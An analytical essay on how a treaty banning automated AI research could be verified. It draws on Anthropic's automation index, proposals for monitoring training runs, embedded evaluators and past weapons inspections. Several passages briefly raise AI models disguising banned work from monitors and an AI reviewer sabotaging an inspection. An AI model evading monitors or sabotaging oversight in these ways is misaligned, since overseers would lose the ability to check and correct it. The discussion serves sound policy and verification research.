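Anthropic tried to put a number on it in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels and gives the results for August:

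| Level | Who does the work | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys the solution alone | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI helps less, or not at all | Less than 10% |

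The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February. The other two shares follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 at the finest level. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

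The sample of 15,000 tasks still gives outsiders much better evidence than Anthropic had used before. The company's February risk report judged the risk from automated research very low, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

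But a model that grades tasks from written records can overstate or understate Claude's role. If a scientist made the important decision over lunch, the records may show Claude doing the whole task. If an engineer typed "looks good" without reading anything, the grader may count that as supervision. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

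Treaty inspectors could reduce the first of these problems by rating some of the tasks themselves. If they picked 400 at random and put 26% of them at AL4, chance alone would leave a margin of error of about four percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.043

That would be accurate enough for most purposes, provided that inspectors could see the records and everyone agreed on what separates AL3 from AL4. A company under a treaty would want as many tasks as possible classified as AL3 or below. It could achieve this by adding human sign-offs to some tasks, without changing who came up with the ideas.

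An average can also miss the activity the treaty prohibits. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about one fleet of agents that designs a successor on its own. If that fleet did 1% of a company's research, a random sample of 400 tasks would include about four of its tasks, and a few mistaken ratings could hide them. To find a recursion, inspectors would have to search for the fleet itself, using the index mainly to decide when to start.

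Inspectors looking for a restricted activity could at least search the records that AI agents leave of their work. Human researchers leave no comparable record. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

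### Ways to verify a ban on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether a country complies with limits on AI research. Scher assumes an agreement like MIRI's draft, which would ban some research whether people or machines do it, but does not specify exactly which research. Under such a rule, inspectors would not have to determine whether an AI system did the research autonomously. The rule would also stop human scientists from doing the banned research, which the activity-based rule in this comparison would let them do.

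Of the 28 mechanisms, eight are for covert projects, 12 for companies and other organizations that declare themselves, five for the use of declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher says that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One of these is a public announcement by leaders that taking part in secret AI research is a serious offense, even for people following orders.

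Scher favors automated checks for declared companies. Software could read the inputs and outputs of AI models running on monitored chips and flag any models that were planning experiments or writing code for banned research. This would work particularly well for automated research, because AI agents do much of their reasoning in text that a company can store. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems intensively also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But users or the models themselves might disguise the work, and the method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant chips.

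An AI reviewer could also screen a company's code and tell human inspectors only whether it had found a violation, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all of its code, that nobody could trick the reviewer, and that the reviewer wasn't sabotaging the inspection. Sabotage is a real concern when one AI model checks the work of others.

Scher suggests placing auditors in AI companies, just as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also register their research plans in advance. If inspectors later found banned research, either the authorities had approved it by mistake or the company had evaded registration, and the company would find it hard to claim an innocent misunderstanding.

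Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. He cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, for about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which would allow much of this work to continue without breaking the rules on chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually want to test them on a bigger cluster. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the training code on monitored clusters for undeclared methods.

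He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and perhaps asylum for the whistleblower's family.

Automation weakens this method. A secret project today needs experts, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, few enough to keep track of. Once AI systems can do the research, a project needs only computing power, and a government might run it with a handful of trusted officials. Any of them could still talk, but the nearer a country came to full automation, the less inspectors could count on someone inside to report the project.

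Whistleblower channels would be easy to set up, but Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the other mechanisms for surveillance and political repression. He is unsure how easy a ban would be to verify.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic already has something close to Scher's resident auditors. On September 12, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly pledged to do the same. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's." They could watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and talk to staff.

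On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This arrangement is separate from METR's study of the company's acceleration. Anthropic can't veto what the six publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

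Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has a narrow assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, but was still settling the details when it announced the partnership in September.

OpenAI was further behind. It said in October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports. It had just fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The company had still not presented its plan in mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur,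 mais impose des limites*.

An activity-based rule needs the kind of evidence the METR team can gather. Someone who spends months in the office can see who proposes experiments, whether anyone ever rejects an agent's plan, and what happens when an engineer goes on vacation. They could learn little of this from a finished model or a count of chips.

Two exclusions matter, though. The team can't see customers' data, so it would not find out if a customer was using Claude for its own automated research. It also can't normally see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. An inspector checking whether an AI had designed the next model would want to see the design and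 find out where it came from.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank doesn't choose who comes. The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic selected it and set the terms. A rival state would want its own inspectors, with access that a company couldn't withdraw, and in return it would have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

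### How much autonomy is too much

Inspectors with perfect access to Anthropic in August 2026 would still have needed a definition of the prohibited work to judge whether the company was complying with the treaty. If the treaty had prohibited only work at AL5, the company would have complied completely. If it had also prohibited work at AL4, about a quarter of the company's research would have been illegal, and if the prohibition had started at AL3, nearly all of it would have been.

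Hendrycks and Khoja define recursion as fully autonomous research, which corresponds to AL5 on Epoch's scale. But they also write that human oversight during a recursion "would be minimal," which implies that some oversight remains. By that description, a laboratory where people supervise very lightly might be undergoing a recursion while still at AL4.

A line at AL5 would be the easiest to defend in negotiations because it would ban nothing that a company like Anthropic says it does now. But it might also allow most of what rivals fear. This autumn, METR found that Anthropic was progressing at almost twice its earlier rate. Yet METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat published. In its May review, METR had already criticized Anthropic for overlooking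 the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Negotiators could try to avoid the scale by requiring human approval, for example of every experiment above a certain size. Inspectors could check the signatures, but couldn't tell from them how long each review took. If the agents propose 200 experiments a day and one scientist approves them all in an eight-hour shift, she has 2.4 minutes for each. If the agents improve and propose 2,000, she has about 14 seconds.

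The treaty could set a minimum time for a supervising scientist to spend on each decision, or limit the number of agents per supervisor. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, and a country with more scientists to spare would find it easier to meet. A country behind in automation would want a strict number, and the leader would want a loose one. Both governments could learn from the inspectors' records how much time the scientist spent on each experiment, but they would have to decide how much time counts as directing the research.

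## Does a training run show what it is for?

Under a purpose-based rule, inspectors would have to judge a run's purpose during training, before there is any automated research to supervise. Supporters believe that anyone who examines a run closely enough can tell what it is for. Critics doubt this, so they would rather count operations, test models or watch what the models do. The disagreement is partly about facts, so it helps to see when the two example runs first differ.

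### From the first day to the first customer

Before training starts, the two companies differ only in their documents. One has a sales forecast for a coding assistant, and the other has a plan to automate its laboratory. An inspector who found both documents would know what each training run is for, but inspecting the data center would not turn them up because they are in an office.

Pretraining begins on day 1, and for the first 90 days both models learn to predict the next piece of text from the same data, with the same code. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to monitor large training runs, but acknowledged that there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime. The two kinds of training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

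If a company hasn't yet decided what to do with its model, there is no purpose for an inspector to find.

Post-training begins on day 91. The coding company gives its model broken programs and rewards it when the repaired versions pass their tests. The research company does the same, since its model will have to write software too, and then adds tasks from AI research, such as speeding up the code that trains a small model. This is the first time the chips in the two buildings might do different work, and most of the computation is already done. The runs are identical for 99% of the computation if post-training uses 1% of the total, and for 70% if it uses 30%.

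The research company could also leave those tasks out, train the same coding assistant as its neighbor, and then rely on instructions and extra software to make it work as a researcher. This might produce a worse researcher, but nobody outside the leading companies knows how much worse.

The difference is clearest once people start using the models. One company uses its chips to answer customers' programming questions, while the other uses them to run agents that propose and test changes to the next model. An inspector with access to the logs could probably tell these uses apart, but by then the research company already has the model that the rule was meant to prevent.

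### Three meanings of "purpose"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "purpose", which can mean what the developer's leaders intend, what the developer designed the training to optimize, or what people later use the model for. Each of these kinds of purpose leaves evidence in a different place.

| Meaning of purpose | Coding run | Research run | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders intend | Sell a coding assistant | Automate AI research | Plans, budgets, staff |
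| What training optimizes | Predicting text, then passing software tests | Predicting text, then passing software tests and perhaps research tasks | Training code, data and rewards |
| What people use the model for | Customers' programming | In-house experiments | Logs of the model's work |

Inspectors depend on documents and people to learn what a company's leaders intend. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to help verify claims about how a company develops its models, but employees can report only what they know. An engineer who prepares the pretraining data could truthfully say that nobody has told her what the model is for.

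The training objective is a much more exact kind of purpose, because an inspector with access to the code can see how the model is scored. During pretraining, the score measures how well the model predicts text. In this sense the two runs have the same purpose for 90 days, and that purpose is neither selling software nor automating research. Post-training rewards are more informative, but a reward for fixing broken programs would suit almost any plan that needs a good programmer.

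How a model is used also leaves plenty of evidence, but only after training. A company can then change that use in an afternoon.

A single run can have a permitted purpose in one sense and a prohibited purpose in another. Suppose the research company trains only on ordinary programming and sells the model for a year to raise money for its laboratory. Its intention is prohibited from the start, but its training and its first year of use look entirely commercial. If a treaty prohibited training "for the purpose of" automating research without defining "purpose", the company's government could defend it by using a different meaning from the one its accuser used.

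### What a verified training record can prove

To learn what a run optimized, inspectors need a record they can trust. Otherwise a company could give them the files of a harmless run that never took place. Shavit's proposal ties the record to what was in the chips' memory.

The record, or "training transcript," contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints saved along the way. The settings include the random seed, a number that determines the run's random choices. Built-in software on each chip interrupts the chip's work at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and computes a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint of the data. The inspector can't reconstruct the weights from the hash, but if the company later substitutes other weights, they won't match it.

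Inspectors then choose some chips at random and read their hashes. For each hash, the company has to supply a transcript that leads to the matching weights. Inspectors rerun only the training between pairs of neighboring checkpoints, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. They do this on a small cluster that both sides trust and see whether they get nearly the same result. An exact match is unlikely, because small hardware errors change the results even when the company is honest.

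Catching a large prohibited run would take few inspections. Shavit considered an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, each saving its weights about once every ten days. To have a 90% chance of catching a run well above 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end, inspectors would have to sample about 60 chips a year. For a run above 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, they would have to sample about 3,000. Post-training that used 1% as much computation as the example's pretraining would use 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the lower threshold. So if the research company hid its research tasks in a short extra round of training, inspectors might have to sample about 50 times as many chips to find it.

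With a verified transcript, inspectors could establish how much computation the run used, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, and what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning. They could also test the resulting model. Shavit suggests that rules could combine these facts, for example by limiting the test scores of any model trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code. Such a rule would come close to regulating purpose, but inspectors would still be checking amounts, methods and scores.

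Researchers disagree about how soon any of this will be possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the origin of training data among the things inspectors could verify in 2025 or soon afterwards. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested methods for checking which data produced a model. One method has the company commit to a random seed before training, so that it can't choose a convenient one afterwards. Another checks for the temporary improvement a model shows on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the company says it had just used, the claim is doubtful. These methods caught many kinds of forgery, including every attack then known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained.

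Shavit was more cautious about proving a whole transcript, and left a secure method to future research. Other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the rerun test, and a state might be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run, and a company can't commit to that data in advance as it can to a fixed collection of texts. The proof is therefore least developed for the stage where the two example runs might first differ.

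More recent proposals would check a data center's work without new chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, suggests attaching devices to the network cables to hash the data going in and out of a group of chips. Inspectors would later choose random samples, and the company would enter the original data for those samples into an isolated set of computers that released only an agreed answer. The number of checks needn't grow with the size of the data center. If 1% of the company's claims are false, and each check reliably detects a false one, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

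Cankaya distinguishes whether a claimed computation really produced the claimed output, which inspectors can check by repeating it, from whether that computation was allowed. The second question is easy to settle if the rule is a list of approved models, but Cankaya says that "judgement calls" are necessary to decide whether a model's outputs are evidence of a prohibited use. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related method, in which inspectors check how well a permitted computation predicts a random sample of a data center's output. The better the prediction, the less room the operator has to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. But a permitted model could write the same training code for a customer or for a secret research program.

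Even a perfect record shows what a company computed but not why, so the records of the two example runs would still match throughout pretraining.

### Suspicious signs and innocent explanations

Inspectors could look for other signs of purpose in the choice of data and tasks or in how the company organizes its work, but the most obvious signs all have innocent explanations.

The data might contain an unusual amount of machine-learning research and code. But many programmers build machine-learning products, and a coding assistant has to know their tools.

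The company might reward the model for training other models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many public tests that use such tasks. MLE-Bench, for example, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to solve practical problems, using skills that ordinary businesses also pay for.

Inspectors might find that the company tests each new model on AI research. Anthropic does this with every release by asking the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A company that worries about automated research has good reason to run such tests, because they may show that a model is becoming dangerous.

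Internal documents that discuss automating the laboratory would be stronger evidence of a training run's purpose, but they could be forecasts, pitches to investors or warnings from the safety team.

Finally, the company might reserve many of its chips for its own AI agents after training. It could be starting an intelligence recursion, or using its coding assistant to write its own software, as the leading AI companies already do.

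### Commercial models that help build AI

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May. The share had been in the low single digits before the company introduced its coding assistant, Claude Code, in February 2025. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Claude Code was writing about 90% of its own code. Anthropic's engineers use the same product that the company sells to other programmers.

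These figures come from Anthropic, and they measure who writes the code rather than who has the ideas. (The automation index described earlier tries to measure who has the ideas.) Anthropic doesn't divide the 80% among its models, so some of the code may have come from models that outsiders couldn't yet buy. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, and Anthropic's charts mark a period of "internal access" to it. The evidence for shared models is therefore weaker for the newest models, which a company's researchers can use before its customers can.

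A release in June 2026 is better evidence because the company documented what its two versions had in common. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the underlying model was the same, and Anthropic's system card confirms that the weights are identical. The two versions differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that check requests for dangerous subjects and pass any they flag to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

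One of the classifiers looks for attempts to speed up the development of frontier AI, such as building a pretraining pipeline or designing AI chips. An inspector could learn nothing about this restriction from even a perfect record of the training run, because Anthropic added it afterwards. By June 11, two days after the release, the company had already changed how the restriction worked. Anthropic's own staff also used the same Mythos 5 weights for both research and product work. In one example from the system card, the model investigated a new way of steering AI models, and in another it helped a product engineer add an option to Claude Code.

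OpenAI has made a similar claim about a model it sells. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They note that Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested how much AI research commercially available models could do without help. They took research questions from two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't find the answers online. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and chips for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

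The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, abandoned them after small, weak experiments, and then spent days refining negative results. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the drafts weren't good enough, the agents mostly added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, also a public model, which failed in much the same ways. They could not test Fable 5 because of Anthropic's restrictions on AI research.

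The experiment was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the failures were clear, and the agents' success with engineering is harder to dismiss because most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

Publicly available models already do much of the practical work of AI research, so it would be normal for an inspector to find a company using its commercial model this way. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary commercial training can produce a model that does all of AI research. The missing abilities might require special training, in which case a research run would have to look different from a commercial one.

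### How much a suspicious sign is worth

Suppose that, before examining a run, inspectors think there is a 10% chance it is prohibited. They then find a trace, such as training tasks drawn from machine learning, that appears in 90% of prohibited runs and 70% of permitted ones. These percentages are invented, but the calculation works with any others.

Among 1,000 such runs, 100 are prohibited and 900 are permitted. The trace appears in 90 of the prohibited runs and 630 of the permitted ones:

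90 ÷ (90 + 630) = 12.5%

The trace appears in 90% of prohibited runs and 70% of permitted ones, so finding it raises the inspectors' estimate of the chance that a run is prohibited only from 10% to 12.5%. The size of that increase depends much more on the ratio between the two rates, here about 1.3, than on how common the trace is in prohibited runs.

Now suppose that a different trace is ten times as common in prohibited runs, appearing in 90% of them and 9% of permitted ones:

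90 ÷ (90 + 81) ≈ 53%

That would justify a closer inspection, but it would be a poor basis for sabotaging a data center, because nearly half of such accusations would be wrong. A written instruction to let AI agents design the next model without human approval might be a trace of this kind, but an interest in machine-learning tasks almost certainly isn't.

Inspectors could try to combine several weak traces. If each were as weak as the first one and they were all independent, five would raise the suspicion to 28%, and it would take nine to pass 50%. But the traces probably aren't independent. A company that wants its assistant to be good at machine learning will choose data, training tasks and tests to suit that goal, all for the same commercial reason. An inspector who counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would be too confident.

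The absence of a weak trace can be more informative. In the first example, 10 prohibited and 270 permitted runs lack the trace, so not finding it would lower the probability that a run is prohibited from 10% to about 3.6%. But this works only if companies don't know what the inspectors are looking for, because a company with something to hide would otherwise have good reason to remove the trace.

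The ratio can also change as the industry changes. A few years ago, it would have been unusual for a company to have its model write most of its code, so the practice might have been a useful sign that the company was trying to automate research. Companies now do this with commercial models, so it is a much weaker sign.

### What would make purpose visible

A blind trial could show whether inspectors can do better than this. Developers would post-train 40 copies of the same base model, 20 as commercial coding assistants and 20 as automated researchers. The teams training the automated researchers would try to disguise what they were doing. Inspectors would receive verified records of all 40 and have to say in advance which traces they would look for.

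A trace found in 18 of the research runs and 14 of the coding runs would be as weak as the one in the first example. One found in 18 of the research runs and only 2 of the coding runs would be nine times as common among the research runs, enough to raise a 10% suspicion to 50%. With only 20 runs of each kind, the estimates would be rough, but a result like the second, repeated with other developers, would be good evidence that a purpose-based rule could work in post-training.

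Purpose might also be visible if automated researchers turn out to need a distinctive kind of training. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI system could reliably judge the quality of research, developers could use it in reinforcement learning to make rapid progress. The AI reviewers in their experiment rejected the bad papers, but there were no good papers, so the experiment didn't show whether they would have accepted one. If developers could teach research judgment only by training models on thousands of open-ended AI projects, the training records would contain much work that an ordinary coding assistant might not need.

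If experts accepted research produced by a commercial model that had no special training for it, that would count strongly against a purpose-based rule. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, which could show whether the models have improved. To know whether special training caused any improvement, they would also need the developers' training records, which are normally secret.

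A company might not need to teach a model research judgment. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this sort of work. If that is right, a model trained as an excellent engineer could automate much of AI research, and its training might look the same as a coding assistant's.

None of these findings about post-training would help during the first 90 days. Pretraining would reveal a purpose only if developers of automated researchers chose different data or settings from the start, and would lose a good deal of performance by using the ordinary ones.

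## How weapons inspectors have judged purpose

Weapons inspectors have had to judge the purpose of equipment that has both peaceful and military uses. A fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax, and a large radar can track satellites or incoming warheads. Four cases since the 1960s give some idea of what evidence could settle the question and how long it took.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

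After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that it did. Iraq said it had none and admitted only to a small program of military research, in which ten people had written ten papers.

But Iraq had also bought a great deal of growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use them to diagnose infections, and Iraq said these were for its hospitals. In April 1995 UNSCOM compared the purchases with the hospitals' needs, in a report published by the United Nations (1995). By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg of such media a year. In 1988 alone, an Iraqi procurement agency imported nearly 39,000 kg:

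39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years of hospital use

The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four to five years, so the hospitals could have used about 1,000 kg before the guarantee ran out.

The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals normally buy packs of 0.1 to 1 kg because media spoil quickly once opened. The agency had bought only a few types, which did not include the ones hospitals use most. The types it bought were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, both of which Iraq had admitted researching.

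Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake. But UNSCOM had evidence of more purchases in 1989 and 1990, and the health ministry had kept ordering its usual small packs throughout. Inspectors found about 22 of the 39 tonnes in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to hospitals in the provinces, and that rioters had destroyed them there along with the paperwork. It had apparently sent nothing to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced some delivery documents but later admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

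UNSCOM took a long time to assemble this case. It first tried to account fully for Iraq's growth media and equipment in autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. That December, it asked several governments for records of sales to Iraq. The news agency JTA later reported that Israel had supplied documents on 10 tonnes of media sold by a British company. UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. On July 1, more than four years after the Security Council's order, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced large quantities of two agents.

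Iraq initially denied having put biological agents into weapons. On August 7, 1995, Hussein Kamel, a general who had run Iraq's weapons programs, left for Jordan. Ten days later, Iraqi officials acknowledged filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with the agents, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

Even Iraq's July admission may not have resulted from the growth media evidence alone. Iraq had said it would discuss biological weapons if it saw progress toward ending its isolation, so it may have hoped for relief from sanctions. UNSCOM's final report, which a US Senate report quotes in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, gives more credit to the import evidence. Either way, the inspectors had shown that Iraq's explanation was false before Iraq admitted it.

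The inspectors reasoned in a similar way about a factory called Al Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed from single-celled organisms. The design included expensive filters for the air entering and leaving an animal house, which a feed plant did not need but someone planning to infect animals in experiments would want. Iraq said the plant was to be one of the world's largest of its kind, yet could not produce any public announcement of it. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter to say it was going to a different site.

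By spring 1995 UNSCOM had 24 cameras at Iraqi biological sites, 16 of them at Al Hakam. The cameras could record what the factory was doing then, but inspectors had to rely on its design and paperwork to work out why Iraq had built it. Iraq eventually said Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax in 1990.

### A radar in the wrong place

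The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. Large radars worried the negotiators because they take years to build, and a country that already had a network of them could add interceptors relatively quickly. But both countries wanted radars to warn them of an attack.

The negotiators settled this partly by geography. Article VI(b), as published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward." A radar on the border that faces outward can detect approaching missiles but is poorly placed to direct the defense of the country behind it. The treaty also allowed large radars elsewhere if their purpose was to track objects in space.

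In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

The Americans could test that claim without visiting the radar. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains instructions for negotiators in 1988, notes that the radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced across 4,600 km of Soviet territory. Its antenna was tilted to watch the horizon, as an early-warning radar must, rather than to look far into space. It could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and the Soviet Union had other radars that tracked satellites better. It also resembled known early-warning radars and filled a large gap in their coverage.

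By January 1984 the Reagan administration had told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation. It reached this judgment much faster than UNSCOM did its work in Iraq, because satellite images could show the two most important facts.

Getting inside the radar revealed surprisingly little about its purpose. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen, four of their staff and two scientists tour the site for four hours. They took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of concrete. *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that they found the building shoddy and unprotected against a nuclear blast. They concluded that it would probably never be usable for missile defense and did not yet violate the treaty. The State Department was not persuaded. The visitors had learned a lot about the quality of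 the building, but the objection to the radar was that it was in Siberia and faced the wrong way.

Soviet officials knew this too. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control official, wrote in an internal note, since published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b). The Soviet Union publicly admitted the violation in October 1989, about six years after the satellites found the radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was in the wrong place and implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about its purpose. Workers began to dismantle it the following spring.

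The Americans were right that the radar was not for tracking spacecraft. Their worst suspicion, that it would direct interceptors in a nationwide missile defense, is less well supported. Katayev wrote that the antenna pointed inward to cover the direction of a missile attack from the northeast, which is what an early-warning radar does. The Americans conceded in their 1988 instructions that comparing radars by their physical features would lead to "ambiguous conclusions" about whether they were for early warning or missile defense. The distinction hardly mattered under this treaty, which prohibited both kinds of radar at Krasnoyarsk.

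### Iran's detonators and an empty building

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends most of its inspection effort on nuclear material, which is easier to verify than purpose. A state with a full safeguards agreement declares all its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. For each part of a plant, they check an account:

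missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Small differences are normal, since no measurement is exact. The agency treats a loss as serious if it is roughly what a first bomb might take, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its standard agreement, written in the early 1970s, says the aim is to detect the diversion of such amounts to weapons "or for purposes unknown." So if that much is missing, inspectors do not have to find out what anyone wanted it for.

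This method does not work for research on how to build a bomb, much of which needs no nuclear material. Engineers can, for example, test detonators and conventional explosives or model an explosion on a computer. Iran insisted that its nuclear program had always been peaceful and that its work on detonators was for other uses. In November 2011 the IAEA published a long list of reasons to doubt this, based on its own inquiries and information from more than ten governments. The list included attempts to buy high-speed switches, high-speed cameras and neutron sources, which have other uses but would also be useful to a weapons designer.

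The agency gave its final assessment in December 2015, as part of that year's nuclear deal. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to developing a nuclear weapon, and that some of this work continued later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material to any of this work.

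One piece of evidence was a type of detonator that can set off several explosive charges at almost exactly the same moment. The International Atomic Energy Agency accepted that such detonators have civilian and conventional military uses, but judged that the ones Iran had developed also had characteristics relevant to a nuclear weapon.

Another was a building at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. Iran said it had used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The agency suspected that the building had once held a large chamber for explosive tests. From early 2012, satellite images showed extensive construction and earthmoving around it. When the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, went inside in September 2015, he found it empty and recently renovated. Samples contained two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything. The agency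 said its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose, but it didn't say what the purpose had been. It also said the construction had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

The agency's governing board closed the matter in December 2015, more than 13 years after the world learned of Iran's secret nuclear sites, but new evidence reopened it. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Inspectors were still revising their account in May 2025, when the agency concluded that three of these places had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

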